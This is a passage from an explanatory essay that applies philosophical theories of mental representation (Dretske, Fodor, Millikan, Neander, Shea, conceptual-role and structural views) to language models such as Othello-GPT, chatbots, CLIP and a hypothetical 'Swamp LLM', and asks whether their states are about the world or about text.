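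The causal chain from cats to a language model passes through people's beliefs about cats and the sentences they write. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the model represents the links closer to it, word statistics and human beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it represents the cats themselves, at least where training rewarded accuracy. Both sides can accept the same chain, so describing it in more detail would not settle their disagreement.

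Neander solves this by asking which response was the means to the other. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to patterns of light because that was a way of responding to small moving things, so its states are about those things rather than the light. Neander developed this test for perception, but it extends naturally to language models. When judges reward accurate answers about cats, training plausibly favours responses to sentences because they are a means of responding to facts about cats. The same claim is much harder to defend for pre-training, where the reward depends only on text.

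In Dretske's solution, the reasoning condition helps determine what is represented. He suggested that an animal represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because no fixed list of nearer signals would then cover every case. Similarly, if a prompt introduces a made-up name for Canberra, a language model can apply what it has learned about Canberra to the new name.

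Philosophers disagree about whether open-ended learning solves the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A skeptic can also object that every new route the model learns still runs through text. But the skeptic then has to explain what these endlessly varied texts have in common, and the obvious answer is that they are about Canberra.

### What each theory requires

In the table, a condition is "required" if a state cannot have content without meeting it, and "helpful" if meeting it can help give a state content or help determine what that content is.

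| Theory | Causal condition | Reasoning condition | Function condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, from 1986 | Required, as indication | Helpful, through flexible learning | Required |
| Fodor | Required | Required | Irrelevant |
| Millikan | Helpful | Irrelevant | Required |
| Neander, for perception | Required | Irrelevant | Required |
| Shea | Helpful | Required, as robust behaviour | Required |
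| Structural | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Conceptual-role | Irrelevant or helpful, depending on the version | Required | Irrelevant |

Millikan and Neander differ on the causal condition. Millikan's theory mainly requires that a state corresponded to something often enough in the past for responses to that state to succeed. A honeybee's dance, for example, represents where nectar is because the bees that follow it normally find food only if nectar is there. Millikan points out that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow, so not every representation has to be caused by the thing it represents. Information plays a larger role in Millikan's later work, however. Both theories apply to frogs, so neither requires anything like human reasoning.

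Shea's theory comes closest to requiring all three conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system must produce some outcome robustly, and selection, learning, survival or design must explain why it does. Its internal parts must also have a useful relation to the world, which can be either a correlation or a match in structure. Because either relation is enough, a causal connection is helpful but not required.

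In a reply to critics, Shea argues that correct representation explains successes of this kind, and that a cluster of features found together in nature underlies them. Such a cluster would plausibly explain why the three conditions are so easy to separate in thought experiments but tend to occur together in animals. Language models are difficult cases partly because training may produce some of these features without the others.

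Structural theories need an additional condition, such as Williams's requirement that the system exploit the structural match. Conceptual-role theories identify a state's content with its role in reasoning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this only for logical words such as "and", but some versions of the theory add a causal link to determine what other concepts refer to.

### Five systems

The next table applies the conditions to four kinds of real model and to the Swamp LLM.

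| System | Causal condition | Reasoning condition | Function condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Only in a thin sense | Yes for legal moves, less clearly beyond them | Yes |
| Text-only model after pre-training | Yes, if chains through text count | Varies by task | Likely in some domains, disputed in others |
| Post-trained chatbot | Yes, on the same terms | Often, but unevenly | Yes where training rewarded accuracy, though critics dispute the content |
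| Model trained on images and text | Yes, through a shorter chain | Depends on the design | Depends on the training |
| Swamp LLM | Not at first | Same as the original model | No, on historical theories |

Othello-GPT has a causal connection to records of board positions, although there was no physical board. The program that generated its random games had to keep these records to find the legal moves. Shea's theory fairly clearly supports the claim that the model represents the board, because its board state supports robust behaviour and training probably kept it for that reason. Fodor's theory supports the claim less, since a model that only lists moves has little opportunity to reason in ways that people would recognize.

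Whether a text-only model represents the world after pre-training depends heavily on the theory of representation. None of Yetman's four conditions concerns a state's history, so a state that carries information and supports robust behaviour can qualify as a representation, though Yetman leaves open whether it represents text or the world. On Neander's test, the state may represent only text. A conceptual-role theorist would look at how the state interacts with other states and might not care how training produced it.

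A post-trained chatbot has a stronger case on every historical theory, and its case is strongest in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks can replace human opinion. Many chatbots now also use search engines and other tools, so one part of a system may connect it to today's weather while another does the reasoning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. If so, asking whether the chatbot as a whole meets a condition may be too crude.

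For models trained on images and text, the design matters more than the presence of images. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with captions. Four photographs and their four captions form 16 possible pairs, and training makes the vectors in the four correct pairs more alike and those in the other 12 less alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires.

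That seems too harsh by their own standards. A state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match thousands of different photographs with thousands of different captions, and they make much the same argument about text. Training does reward agreement with the caption, so a photograph of a wolf captioned "dog" would teach the model the error, but human judges make mistakes too.

Other models, such as LLaVA in the form they describe, keep a language model's weights fixed and learn only a mapping from images into its vectors. On their account, the combined system inherits whatever content the language model already had, and the mapping adds no new reference. They say the same of SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into steps but never learns from the results of the robot's actions. A causal theorist may reasonably hold that the camera contributes more to reference than they allow.

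The theories disagree most about the Swamp LLM. Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea tie content to a history that it lacks. Yetman's conditions and conceptual-role theories support attributing content to it, because it works exactly as the original does. Fodor's test depends on which causes would still operate if others failed, not on how the system arose, so the Swamp LLM may do about as well on it as the original.

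### Matters of degree

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the conditions come in degrees, but they do so in different ways. Causal connections vary in how much information they preserve. Suppose a yes-or-no fact is equally likely to be true or false, and each person in a chain passes it on correctly 90% of the time. The first report carries 0.53 bits of information about the fact, a report of that report carries 0.32, and the next 0.20.

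However, many chains together can compensate for the weakness of each. If three people observe a fact independently, and each is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. A model trained on thousands of independent accounts of an event may therefore have better information about it than somebody who saw it briefly. But if the accounts were all copied from one another, having more of them would add no information.

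Robustness depends on the range of circumstances a system can handle. On Shea's theory, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not behave robustly, but one that also responds to changes in light is minimally robust. There is no obvious point on this scale where representation must begin, which is one reason people who agree about a model's test results can disagree about whether it represents anything.

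Functions are harder to measure on a single scale, because selection often favours a series of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found better pasture and became healthier. All of these effects helped the trait spread, so it is hard to single out one as its function. Training can likewise favour a state because it tracks a fact, tracks what people believe and predicts their words, as long as the three usually agree.

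In such a case, there may be no precise answer to whether the state is about the world or about text. Bergman (2021), whom the encyclopedia cites, accepts this kind of indeterminacy for the frog and compares it to ordinary vagueness. The comparison might also fit many states of a pre-trained model. Their content would still not be arbitrary, since a state that tracks cats, beliefs about cats and sentences about cats is not about bridges.
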